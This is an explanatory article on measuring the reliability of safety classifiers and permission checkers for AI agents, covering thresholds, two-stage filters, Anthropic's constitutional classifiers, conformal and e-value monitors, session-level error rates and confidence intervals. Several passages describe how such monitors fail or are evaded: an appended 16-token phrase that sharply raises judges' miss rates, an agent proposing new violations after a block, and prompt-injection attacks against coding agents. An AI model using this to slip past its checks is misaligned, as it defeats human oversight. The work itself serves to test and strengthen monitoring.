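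To find out why, Chegini and colleagues stopped the reasoning after each token and measured the probability of "unsafe". For one safe input, that probability rose from 9% to 99% during the reasoning. Mistakes like this get some of the highest scores, so no threshold can separate them from correctly flagged unsafe inputs. Na found the same kind of collapse in another reasoning guard. Combining the scores from the two modes recovered most of the benefits of both. Asking the models to state their confidence worked much worse than using label probabilities, and on several datasets gave zero recall at the 1% limit.

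The evaluator must choose the threshold on one set of cases and report the result on another. Suppose a test has ten unsafe cases and the evaluator sets the threshold at the lowest of their scores, so that recall on the test is 100%. A new unsafe case from the same source is equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring lowest and being missed, and expected recall is only 91%. If the evaluator instead sets the threshold to give a fixed false-block rate on the test's own safe cases, the resulting recall is useful for comparing classifiers, but nobody could have chosen that threshold before running the test.

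Kramár and colleagues went further. They chose thresholds using ordinary prompts unrelated to programming, then tested on programming prompts, some of them around a million tokens long. The probe they selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of the short ones and 1.2% of the long ones. Another design wrongly flagged 1.1% of the short prompts and 82% of the long ones at the same threshold. Testing on the same kind of prompts used to set the threshold would have hidden that failure.

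### A cheap filter and a costlier classifier

Running a large model on every action is expensive, so many systems use two stages, including Claude Code's auto mode. A cheap filter scores every case, and the software immediately allows those below the filter's threshold. A costlier classifier then examines only the flagged cases, and the software blocks a case only if the second classifier flags it too. The combined error rates are:

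- recall = filter's recall × share of the unsafe cases flagged by the filter that the second stage also flags
- false-block rate = filter's false-block rate × share of the safe cases flagged by the filter that the second stage also flags

These formulas hold however the two stages' errors are related, because the second factor in each covers only the cases that get past the filter. An evaluator must therefore measure that factor on those cases and can't substitute rates measured for the second classifier on its own.

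For example, suppose the filter flags 95% of unsafe cases and 10% of safe ones, while the second classifier, tested alone on all cases, flags 90% and 1%. If their errors were independent, multiplying these rates would give a recall of 85.5% and a false-block rate of 0.1%. But both classifiers will often flag a safe command that resembles a dangerous one. If the filter flags every safe case that the second classifier would block, the combined false-block rate is 1%, ten times the estimate. If it flags none of them, the rate is zero. The combined recall must be between 85% and 90%.

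In general, each combined rate is at most the smaller of the two separate rates and at least their sum minus 1, or zero if that is negative. *What Can Be Enforced?* gives similar limits for the opposite arrangement, in which software blocks an action if any one of several judges flags it. This lowers the miss rate but raises the false-block rate, which is at most the sum of the judges' separate false-block rates.

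A two-stage system of the first kind cannot catch more than its weaker stage would alone, so the filter needs very high recall. Its false-block rate can be high, because its false alarms only use extra computing time.

The average compute per case is the filter's compute plus the second stage's compute multiplied by the share of cases passed on. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a filter that uses about a third as much compute as the second stage and passes on about 10% of traffic. The total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. The filter accounts for 77% of that, so a filter that uses less compute would save more than passing on fewer cases.

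Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds on the first stage. Their system allows prompts that the probe scores low, blocks those it scores high and sends only the rest to a larger model. When it passed about 8% of prompts on to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weighted error was lower than for either classifier alone. When it passed on fewer, the error was still lower than for Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of Flash's cost. The error bars overlap a good deal, so the saving is much better established than the reduction in error. Passing on more prompts than the optimum increased the error, because the larger model's decisions replaced the probe's on cases that the probe handled better.

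### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers show how these choices work out on production traffic. They are guard models meant to keep Claude from helping people make chemical, biological and other weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what is allowed.

According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an early prototype with thresholds set for robustness refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. For an improved version, the researchers tried combinations of thresholds for its two classifiers, one reading prompts and one reading responses. They chose the combination with the highest recall on attack prompts that kept false blocks within fixed limits on two public datasets. One limit allowed false blocks to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat,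 a collection of real chats. On 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, refusals then rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs.

The second generation uses a linear probe as its filter. The probe is a very small classifier that reads the internal activations Claude computes anyway while writing a response, so it needs almost no extra compute. The second stage combines the probe's score with that of a fine-tuned language model. In December 2025, Anthropic ran this system in a shadow deployment, scoring real traffic without acting on it. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of queries. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra compute at roughly 1%.

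Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the two figures measure different things. The first is an increase in refused conversations under rules about chemical weapons alone. The second is a share of queries under rules that also cover biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a conversation can contain many queries. Cunningham and colleagues provide a closer comparison, which includes a later version of the first-generation design:

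| System | Relative computing cost | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and response together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two language models in two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and language model combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system refuses about a third fewer queries than the first-generation design, but slightly more than the two systems in between. It reduces compute by a much larger proportion, though not all of that reduction comes from using two stages, since a newer second-stage model alone cut compute by a factor of three.

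Anthropic's page also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so 0.05% is best read as a rough upper limit on the false-block rate. The refusal rate also doesn't measure how many harmful requests got through. Anthropic tested that separately by having people try to defeat the classifiers. These testers found serious failures less often in the final system (0.005 per thousand attempts) than in the first-generation design (0.019 per thousand).

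### Letting the classifier abstain

A classifier can abstain when its confidence is below some limit and leave the case to a person or a larger model. Coverage is the share of cases it still decides, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. A risk–coverage curve plots the two against each other. Suppose a classifier makes ten decisions, and its fifth, seventh and tenth most confident ones are wrong. The last two columns give the average cost per case, in units of one review:

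| Coverage | Errors left | Selective risk | Cost if an error costs 2 | Cost if an error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 30% | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 2 | 22% | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 60% | 1 | 17% | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 40% | 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If an error costs as much as two reviews, it is best to pass on only the least confident case. If it costs as much as ten, it is best to pass on six. The formula comes from *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026):

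average cost = cost of an error × selective risk × coverage + cost of a review × (1 − coverage)

When the cost ratio in that paper was low, the best policy was to accept every prediction. At a ratio of 20, the best policy was to pass on every case with an uncertainty above 0.236. The formula doesn't account for mistakes by whoever receives the case.

The risk falls faster when confidence better separates right decisions from wrong ones, as Hu's results for human review showed. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) likewise found that poor ranking limits coverage more than miscalibration does.

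When unsafe cases are rare, selective risk has the same weakness as accuracy, because a program that allows everything scores very well. An evaluator should therefore separately count the misses among the cases decided automatically.

#### Passing cases to a larger model

*Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* (ICML 2026) tested 18 guard models from four families on ten benchmarks. Before correction, their ECEs ranged from 6% to 28%. Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression brought most of them below 2.5%. The study then used a 2-billion-parameter guard to classify the clear cases and pass uncertain ones to an 8-billion-parameter guard. The pair's accuracy was within one percentage point of the larger guard's, at 55% lower cost. If cost is proportional to size, the small guard costs 25% as much as the large one, so about 20% of inputs must have gone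 to the large guard.

The importance of a one-point loss in accuracy depends on which errors cause it. If nearly all traffic is safe and the loss consists entirely of extra false blocks, it could raise a guard's false-block rate from 1% to about 2%. The benefit of calibration also depends on the method. Temperature scaling can't improve the choice of which cases to pass on, but it lets an operator set the limit as a meaningful probability. Platt scaling can change the choice because it shifts which cases are closest to 50%.

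A system can decide which inputs to pass on without relying on the small guard model's estimate of its own uncertainty. *SafeRoute* (2025) sends only the hard inputs from a small guard to a large one. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) trains a second model on several signals from an LLM content moderator's output to predict when a person should take over.

#### Passing cases to a person

*READY or Not* (2026) points out that when uncertain cases go to a person, the reliability of the whole system depends on the review process. The paper sets a minimum reliability, uses held-out data to check which review policies meet it, and picks the cheapest one that does.

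Reviewers also get worse as they get busier. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) applies earlier models of reviewer fatigue to guards that check agents' actions. The best threshold then depends on the reviewer's workload. In an invented example, a low threshold sends a reviewer 200 actions a day, 10 of them unsafe, and the tired reviewer recognizes 60% of the unsafe ones, or 6 on average. A higher threshold sends 50 actions, 8 of them unsafe, and the reviewer recognizes 95% of those, or 7.6 on average. The higher threshold catches more unsafe actions overall, even though the classifier misses two more.

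### Conformal thresholds

A threshold chosen to keep misses below 5% on one set of cases may let more through on the next. Conformal calibration allows for this. It needs the scores of n known unsafe cases that played no part in training the classifier, and a limit α on the miss rate:

1. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest.
2. Calculate α × (n + 1) and drop the fraction to get a whole number k.
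3. Block every case that scores at or above the k-th lowest score. If k is 0, block everything.

With 52 unsafe cases and a limit of 5%, 0.05 × 53 = 2.65, which rounds down to k = 2. If the three lowest scores are 0.08, 0.21 and 0.26, the threshold is the second, 0.21. With a limit of 1%, 0.01 × 53 = 0.53, so k is 0 and the software has to block everything. To pass anything on, it needs at least 99 unsafe cases for a 1% limit and at least 999 for a 0.1% limit.

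The proof uses the same ranking argument as the test with ten unsafe cases. A new unsafe case is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. The software misses it only if it falls in one of the lowest k places, which has a probability of at most k / (n + 1). With 52 cases and k = 2, the bound is 2/53, or 3.8%. The argument works for any classifier, even a badly calibrated one, because it uses only the order of the scores.

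The guarantee holds on average over the sets of 52 cases that the evaluator might have collected, so the true miss rate for any single set can exceed 5%. This happens whenever fewer than two of the 52 cases come from the lowest-scoring 5% of unsafe cases, which has a probability of about 26% by the binomial formula. An operator who wants more confidence in a particular threshold needs a stricter limit or more cases.

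Nor does the guarantee limit false blocks. *What Can Be Enforced?*, a theory of certified runtime safety from July 2026, tested the method on a curated set of 60 agent actions, using four language models of different sizes as judges. These are the averages over 400 random splits with a miss limit of 10%:

| Judge's parameters | AUROC | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.53 | 0% | 100% |
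| 3 billion | 0.92 | 6.9% | 58% |
| 7 billion | 0.98 | 6.4% | 3% |
| 32 billion | 0.998 | 3.8% | 4% |

Every judge keeps misses within the limit, but the smallest judge does so by blocking everything. The paper tested 23 judges on instructions from AgentDojo with only 35 unsafe cases, half of which were used to set the threshold. With a 5% limit, all 23 had to block everything. With a 10% limit, Gemma-2-9B, one of the better judges, missed 1% of unsafe cases and blocked 78% of safe ones. A certified miss rate therefore means little unless the false-block rate is reported with it.

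### When the guarantee fails

The ranking argument requires the new unsafe case to be exchangeable with the known ones, meaning that every order of the n + 1 cases is equally likely. This holds if all of them are drawn at random from the same pool. Because the requirement concerns only unsafe cases, it still holds if only their prevalence changes, but it fails if a new kind of unsafe action appears.

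The guarantee can also fail because of how an evaluator collects the known cases. Unsafe cases are easiest to find among actions the classifier has already blocked, but those have high scores. A threshold based on them will be too high, and the guarantee won't cover the low-scoring unsafe actions that the classifier has been missing.

Attackers can break the 5% guarantee on the miss rate by changing what the classifier reads. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, adding one fixed 16-token phrase to the text of unsafe cases raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges, at a threshold of 0.5. If an operator could prove that no such change raises the miss rate by more than, say, 3 points at any threshold, calibrating to 2% instead of 5%, which requires at least 49 unsafe cases, would restore the guarantee. Experiments can't prove this because they measure only the effects of the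 attacks tried.

Blocking can change which cases the classifier receives next. The paper describes two agents that behave identically when nothing blocks them. After a block, one stops and the other proposes a new violation. No test on sessions recorded without blocking can distinguish the two agents, although the classifier could miss the second agent's new violation.

The paper also reports rerunning an agent on 389 tasks, with and without a checker. With the 3-billion-parameter judge as the checker, 34 attacks succeeded only when it was off and 5 only when it was on. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. The paper treats the attacks that succeeded only with the checker on as evidence that blocking changed the agent's later actions. Measuring the miss rate in use therefore requires running the agent with the checker on. The guarantee also applies to only one action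 at a time. For a session of many actions, the simplest correction is to divide the limit by the number of actions.

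## Counting errors over a whole session

An agent can take hundreds of actions in one session, so even a small error rate per action can make at least one error likely. For auto mode, Anthropic published a false-block rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%. If a permission checker has these rates and its errors are independent, it has about a 55% chance of blocking at least one action in a harmless session of 200 actions. If an agent attempts five unsafe actions in a session, the checker has about a 61% chance of letting at least one through.

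### From one action to many

The calculation starts from the chance of making no error at all. For one safe action this is 0.996, and for 200 independent ones it is 0.996^200, or 45%. The other 55% of harmless sessions contain at least one false block. In general:

share of sessions with an error = 1 − (1 − error rate per action)^(number of actions)

| Safe actions checked | Sessions with a false block | Unsafe actions attempted | Sessions with a miss |
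|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 1 | 17% |
| 50 | 18% | 2 | 31% |
| 200 | 55% | 5 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 10 | 84% |

Only actions that reach the checker count, and many actions in auto mode skip it. The formula also assumes that the error rate stays constant throughout the session, which can be false for human reviewers. In a test reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

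### Errors that come in clusters

Errors within a session are often related, because the actions share a user, a task and sometimes a misunderstanding. When Anthropic examined auto mode's misses, it found that in most of them the checker had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. A checker that makes this mistake once will probably make it again on the next command in the same session.

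The table shows what this does to sessions with five unsafe actions. The miss rate per action is 17% in every row:

| How the misses are spread | At least one action gets through | All five get through |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 61% | 0.014% |
| 65% miss rate in a fifth of sessions, 5% in the rest | 38% | 2.3% |
| All five missed or all five caught | 17% | 17% |

Clustering makes a session less likely to contain at least one miss, but makes the checker more likely to miss every unsafe action. If each unsafe action does its own damage, such as deleting another file, the chance that at least one gets through matters most. If a single catch would be enough to stop the agent, the chance that all five get through matters most. In that case, assuming that misses are independent could make the checker look over 100 times safer than it is.

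False blocks cluster too. Suppose a tenth of harmless sessions involve unusual work, and the checker wrongly blocks 4% of actions in those sessions and none in the rest. The average false-block rate is still 0.4%, but only 10% of 200-action sessions contain a false block, with about eight in each. Without any assumption about how the errors are related, the share of sessions containing a false block could be anywhere from 0.4% to 80%.

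In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports that a team at the software company Gusto found a denial in roughly 10% of its session transcripts. This is well below 55%, but it doesn't show that errors cluster. Independent false blocks would also affect 10% of sessions if a typical session had about 26 checked actions, and Vorwerck gives no session lengths. The 10% also presumably includes sessions where the denial was correct.

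### One flag for the whole session

Evaluators who score whole sessions usually count a session as flagged if the classifier flags any step in it. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, use this rule. DreamGuard is a small neural network that keeps a running summary of an agent's session. Before each action, it scores both the immediate danger and the risk that has built up, then passes, holds or blocks the action. Its session-level rates are:

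- safety rate: the share of unsafe sessions with at least one hold or block, which is recall per session
- false positive rate: the share of safe sessions with at least one hold or block

Every extra step gives the classifier another chance to flag the session, whether the session is safe or not. A high safety rate can therefore come from flagging almost everything, as happened when Lin and colleagues removed parts of DreamGuard and tested it on ASSEBench's security records:

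| Version | Safety rate | False positive rate | F1 | Flagged before the first hazardous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DreamGuard | 77.2% | 9.8% | 82.9% | 34.8% |
| Without the running summary | 100% | 73.7% | 74.7% | 61.7% |
| Without the first stage of training | 100% | 92.0% | 70.3% | 63.0% |

These figures imply that about 52% of the sessions were unsafe, so flagging every session would give an F1 of 69%, only slightly below the last version's score.

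Giving a classifier more chances to flag errors doesn't guarantee higher recall if it sees less context each time. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tested models that look for errors in step-by-step arguments. When the models judged each step without seeing later ones, they missed 42% of flawed arguments on average, compared with 38% when they read the whole argument. The share of sound arguments that they wrongly flagged ranged from 3% to 82% across models.

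*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39% to 58% of the alarms from mainstream agent monitors were raised on safe sessions. This share is one minus precision, not a false-positive rate as the paper calls it, so it depends on how common unsafe sessions were in the test.

### Flags that come too late or too early

The any-step rule ignores timing. If an agent deletes a database at step 3 and the monitor first flags the session at step 20, the session counts as caught. A session also counts as caught if the monitor mistakenly flags a harmless first step and the agent does something unsafe later.

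Lin and colleagues therefore also report the share of unsafe sessions in which the first flag comes strictly before the first hazardous step. For the full DreamGuard this is 34.8%, less than half its safety rate. Late flags don't account for all of the difference. DreamGuard checks each action before it runs, so a flag on the hazardous step itself would still prevent the harm, but this measure excludes it. Premature flags also raise the score, which is why the two versions that flag most safe sessions score highest. Two annotators agreed on the exact first hazardous step in only 79.6% of these sessions, so a difference of one step may just reflect the labels.

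*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) handles premature flags better. The benchmark labels the first step in each unsafe session at which the agent goes beyond its task. Its early intervention rate is the share of detected unsafe sessions in which the first flag comes on that step or within the next three. Earlier flags get no credit. The rate leaves out missed sessions, so multiplying it by recall gives the share of all unsafe sessions caught in time.

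They tested a set of text patterns, a set of behavioral constraints, a language model (GPT-4.1-mini) and a combination in which the language model judges only the steps that the patterns leave unclear. The test had 108 unsafe and 108 safe sessions, all written by language models from a catalog of 127 incident patterns. The last column applies Bayes' rule at a prevalence of 8.1%:

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Early intervention rate | Share of all unsafe sessions caught in time | Precision |
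|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86% | 78% | 0.23 | 20% | 0.089 |
| 23 types of constraint | 24% | 25% | 0.08 | 2% | 0.08 |
| Language model | 95% | 5.6% | 0.89 | 85% | 0.60 |
| Patterns, then language model | 76% | 44% | 0.40 | 30% | 0.13 |

The text patterns have high recall, but their precision is barely above the 0.081 that flagging every session would give. Even flagging a random step in every session would give an early intervention rate of 0.24, and the patterns' first flag came on average five steps before the agent did anything wrong. The combined detector has the same problems because the patterns can flag a step without the language model's agreement.

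The language model's precision of 0.60 depends on the share of unsafe sessions and on the test set. The researchers chose the 8.1% share of unsafe sessions in their large test set, and if only 1% of sessions were unsafe, precision would be about 0.15. On a larger set of 1,278 sessions, the language model's recall was 62% and its false positive rate 36.4%, which would give a precision of 0.13 at the same 8.1%. The patterns' false positive rate fell from 77.8% to 18.6% on that set, below the language model's. Felicia and colleagues say this happened because the safe sessions were built from the same templates as the patterns, which made them easy for the patterns and hard for the language model. The language model still had a higher early intervention rate, at 0.59 against 0.26 for the patterns.

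On that larger set, the language model's rate fell from 0.71 in sessions of 3 to 8 steps to 0.47 in sessions of 15 to 20 steps, the longest in the benchmark. Reducing the allowed delay from three steps to one cut the overall rate from 0.59 to 0.34, and even a one-step delay is too long for irreversible actions such as deleting a database.

### Limiting false alarms over a whole session

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a monitor as a rule for choosing an alarm time, the first step at which a running statistic passes a limit. A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but later detection. Statisticians have studied this trade-off since at least the 1950s.

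One way to choose the threshold is to apply the conformal method from the previous section to whole safe sessions. Lin and colleagues take the highest score in each safe calibration session and sort these maximums. With 99 safe sessions and a false-alarm limit of 10%, the threshold is the 90th lowest maximum. A new safe session from the same source then has at most a 10% chance of ever exceeding it. A false-alarm limit of 5% requires at least 19 safe sessions.

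The calibration unit affected whether *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for agents that work on machine maintenance, met its target. Thresholds set on single time windows missed the target on simulated engine histories, while thresholds set on whole histories met it on both datasets. The guarantee also depends on the source of the sessions. DreamGuard's thresholds, calibrated on one benchmark, gave false positive rates of 3.7% on new sessions from that benchmark and 29.4% on AgentDojo.

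The same approach can limit misses. *What Can Be Enforced?* shows that an evaluator who calibrates on the lowest-scoring unsafe action in each session does not have to divide the miss limit by the number of actions. But the evaluator needs a representative set of whole labeled sessions.

Another kind of monitor accumulates evidence from step to step. Suppose 40% of steps in unsafe sessions get a high score, compared with 10% in safe ones. A high score is then four times as likely in an unsafe session, so the monitor multiplies the evidence by 4 after a high score and by 60%/90%, or 2/3, after a low one. Starting from 1, the scores high, low, high, high give 4, 2.7, 10.7 and 42.7. For a false-alarm limit of 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 1/0.05 = 20, which happens at the fourth step.

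In a safe session, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, so the evidence behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting money, however long the game lasts. This result, Ville's inequality, limits false alarms without requiring a fixed session length. Statisticians call the accumulated evidence an e-process and its value at any step an e-value. In practice, the multipliers are estimates, and the guarantee can fail if they are wrong.

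### Conformal, confidence-bound and e-value monitors compared

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, July 2026) compares these approaches using four monitors with the same scores and calibration data. The conformal monitor keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit on average over possible calibration sets. The confidence-bound monitor uses a stricter threshold, so that the limit holds for all but a chosen small share of calibration sets. The other two are e-value monitors, one with an alarm level from Ville's inequality and one with a level calibrated on safe sequences.

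One test used step-by-step solutions to math problems, where "unsafe" meant a wrong final answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral 7B solved 26%. The other tests used harmful responses and conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. The researchers measured false alarms per safe sequence, power (recall per sequence) and delay (the average fraction of a sequence that had passed before a correct alarm).

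- False alarms: all the monitors kept to their limits except the e-value monitor based on Ville's inequality, which exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions.
- Power: on the math problems, that same monitor caught the most wrong solutions at low limits, but only by exceeding them. The conformal monitor caught more than the confidence-bound one. The calibrated e-value monitor did best on the provoked conversations, and the two threshold monitors did best on the harmful responses.
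- Delay: the threshold monitors raised their alarms about halfway through the math solutions, and the e-value monitors much later.

The delay comparison has two weaknesses. It measures delay from the start of the sequence, so it doesn't show how long after the first error an alarm came. It also covers only the sequences that each monitor caught, so a monitor that catches additional late errors will look slower.

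The scores mattered more than the statistical method. Schirmer and colleagues initially used a separate model to score Mistral's solutions. When they used Mistral's own token probabilities instead, power at a false-alarm limit of about 30% fell from over 90% to around 50%. A single threshold calibrated on whole sessions is therefore a sensible starting point for a deployment that can use a good scoring model.

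### What to report about sessions

An evaluation should report miss and false-block rates per action, the share of sessions that contain each type of error, and the number of checked actions per session. The session shares should be counted directly from whole sessions, because errors cluster and the shares can't be calculated from the per-action rates alone. For each unsafe session, the evaluation should also report whether the first flag came before, on or after the first unsafe action, and whether the classifier could still stop that action.

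Anthropic says a false block in auto mode leads to a single retry, since the agent usually finds another way. But when Claude Code runs without a user to ask, three blocks in a row end the process. If each retry after a false block has a 50% chance of another false block, a quarter of initial false blocks would end an unattended job.

The best evidence of how much a checker hinders an agent is the share of tasks the agent still completes. In 949 runs per condition, *What Can Be Enforced?* found that an agent completed 25.4% of its tasks without a checker, 24.3% with a checker that blocked 12% of its calls, and 18.0% with one that blocked 78%.

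## How many test cases are enough

A test set of 10,000 actions can be too small to measure the miss rate well. If only 10 of the actions are unsafe and a checker catches all of them, its true miss rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The miss rate is a share of the unsafe cases, so adding safe cases doesn't make it more precise. Anthropic's published false-block rate for auto mode, 0.4%, is therefore much more precise than its published miss rate, 17%. The false-block rate comes from 10,000 ordinary tool calls, while the miss rate comes from 52 unsafe actions that agents attempted in real sessions.

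### The Wilson interval

A 17% miss rate on 52 cases is about 9 misses. A confidence interval gives the range of true miss rates that are consistent with that count. If evaluators repeated the test many times with new cases, about 95% of the intervals from a good 95% method would contain the true rate.

The textbook 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(rate × (1 − rate) / cases). For 9 misses in 52 cases, this gives 7% to 28%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this method for language-model evaluations with many questions, but it works less well on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated evaluations with known true rates and found that with 100 cases, the intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If a test finds no errors, the standard error is zero and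 the interval contains only 0%, even though the classifier may still make errors.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which statisticians have used since 1927. The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from the possible rate instead of the observed one. If the true miss rate were 9.4%, the standard error would be 4.0 points, and the observed 17.3% would be just 1.96 standard errors too high. If it were 29.7%, the observed rate would be just 1.96 standard errors too low. These are the two ends of the interval, and a formula gives them directly:

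interval = (misses + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(misses × catches / cases + 0.96)) / (cases + 3.84)

For auto mode, that is (10.92 ± 5.68) / 55.84, or about 9% to 30%. Here is how the interval narrows if the observed miss rate stays at 17%:

| Misses | Unsafe cases | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 52 | 9% to 30% |
| 34 | 200 | 12% to 23% |
| 170 | 1,000 | 15% to 19% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes roughly four times as many cases. With 40 errors in 10,000 calls, the same formula gives an interval of 0.3% to 0.5% for the false-block rate.

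This uncertainty carries over to everything calculated from the rates. In the previous section, a 17% miss rate gave a 61% chance that at least one of five independent unsafe actions gets through. Across the interval for the miss rate, that chance ranges from 39% to 83%. NEXUS wrongly blocked one of 25 safe plans, so the interval for its false-block rate runs from 0.7% to 19.5%. Its precision at 1% prevalence could therefore be anywhere from 5% to 57%, even if the measured recall is exactly right.

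### When a test finds no misses

Suppose the true miss rate is p and the cases are independent. The chance that a checker catches all n unsafe cases is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, because with any higher rate a perfect result would be even less likely. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

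upper bound ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. No misses in 300 unsafe cases supports a miss rate below about 1%. The exact formula gives 299, and also shows how many cases an evaluator needs if the checker misses one or two:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Cases needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
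| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

The evaluator has to choose the number of cases in advance. Someone who adds cases after every miss until the checker passes has more than a 5% chance of approving a checker that doesn't meet the target.

A checker also has to be much better than the target to pass reliably. One with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 cases, although it meets the 1% target. At a true miss rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

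If one action in 1,000 is unsafe, someone would have to label about 299,000 actions from real use to find 299 unsafe ones. Evaluators therefore often write or generate unsafe cases instead, and many of these cases resemble each other.

### Cases that come in groups

Suppose a language model writes ten variants of each of 30 incidents. A checker that misses one variant will probably miss others of the same incident, so the 300 cases are worth fewer than 300 independent ones. The design effect, a formula from survey statistics, measures how much the grouping inflates the variance of the result:

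design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of cases per group, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two cases in the same group. The formula comes from the variance of the total number of misses in a group, which is the sum of m terms, one per case, plus m × (m − 1) terms for pairs of cases, each ρ times as large. Dividing this sum by m gives the design effect, and dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent cases. With ten variants per incident and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 300 cases are equivalent to about 55 independent ones.

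*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured these effects on tests of mathematics and programming. ρ was about 0.74 for math problems made by filling in templates. The standard deviation of a model's score on 100 problems was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points when they came from only ten templates. Going from five to ten problems per template would lower the standard deviation by only about 2%. Programming tasks from the same code repository were much less alike, with a ρ of about 0.04, but 40 tasks from two repositories still gave an estimate only about as precise as 26 tasks chosen at random.

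These values may not apply to a safety test, because ρ depends on both the cases and the model. But they show why a report should give the number of sources as well as the number of cases. In Miller's data, one reading test had 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and its standard error tripled when the calculation accounted for the grouping of questions by passage.

### 720 attacks in 72 scenarios

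In August 2026, Anthropic published the results of a prompt-injection evaluation it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Trajectory Labs ran each of 72 scenarios ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode.

By the rule of three, 720 independent attempts without a success would put the attack success rate below 0.4%. But the ten runs of a scenario use the same attack, so their results may be strongly correlated. If they always agreed, there would really be only 72 observations, and the bound would be about 4%. The design effect covers the cases in between:

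| Correlation between runs of a scenario | Equivalent independent attempts | Upper bound on attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4% |

The results can't show which row is right, because the correlation can't be estimated when every attempt fails. Other systems' results on the same scenarios could give a rough idea of it. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's own automatic review mode succeeded in 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%). The published figures don't break the successes down by scenario, so they could have come from as few as five scenarios or as many as 42.

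The evaluation measured end-to-end attack success, not the permission checker's miss rate. An attack succeeds only if the agent follows the planted instructions and the safeguards then fail to stop it. The Claude models rarely followed them. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, the average success rate was 0.09%, which is consistent with two successes in 2,160 attempts across three models, so the checker may have had almost no harmful actions to stop. If it had checked only two and stopped both, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 78%.

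A language model's answer can vary from run to run. Averaging several runs on each case reduces that randomness, but not the uncertainty about which cases ended up in the test. If ρ is 0.5, ten runs on each of 52 cases give about as much information as 95 independent cases, and no number of runs can raise that above 104. Anthropic may have averaged runs this way. Its reported 6.6% miss rate for the first stage of auto mode's checker on the 52 cases falls between the rates for three misses (5.8%) and four (7.7%).

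The benefit of repeated runs also depends on whether the evaluator wants to estimate accuracy on the test's own cases or on similar new cases, a distinction NIST makes. Enough runs can make the interval for the first very narrow, but the interval for the second must also account for the choice of cases. Some pairs of models that NIST tested may therefore differ significantly on the first kind of accuracy but not on the second.

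### Resampling whole groups

When the groups differ in size or the metric is complicated, evaluators often use a clustered bootstrap instead of a formula. For a test with 72 scenarios, it works like this:

1. Draw 72 scenarios at random from the test, allowing repeats, and keep all the runs of each one drawn.
2. Calculate the error rate on this new set.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Drop the lowest 2.5% and highest 2.5% of the rates. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

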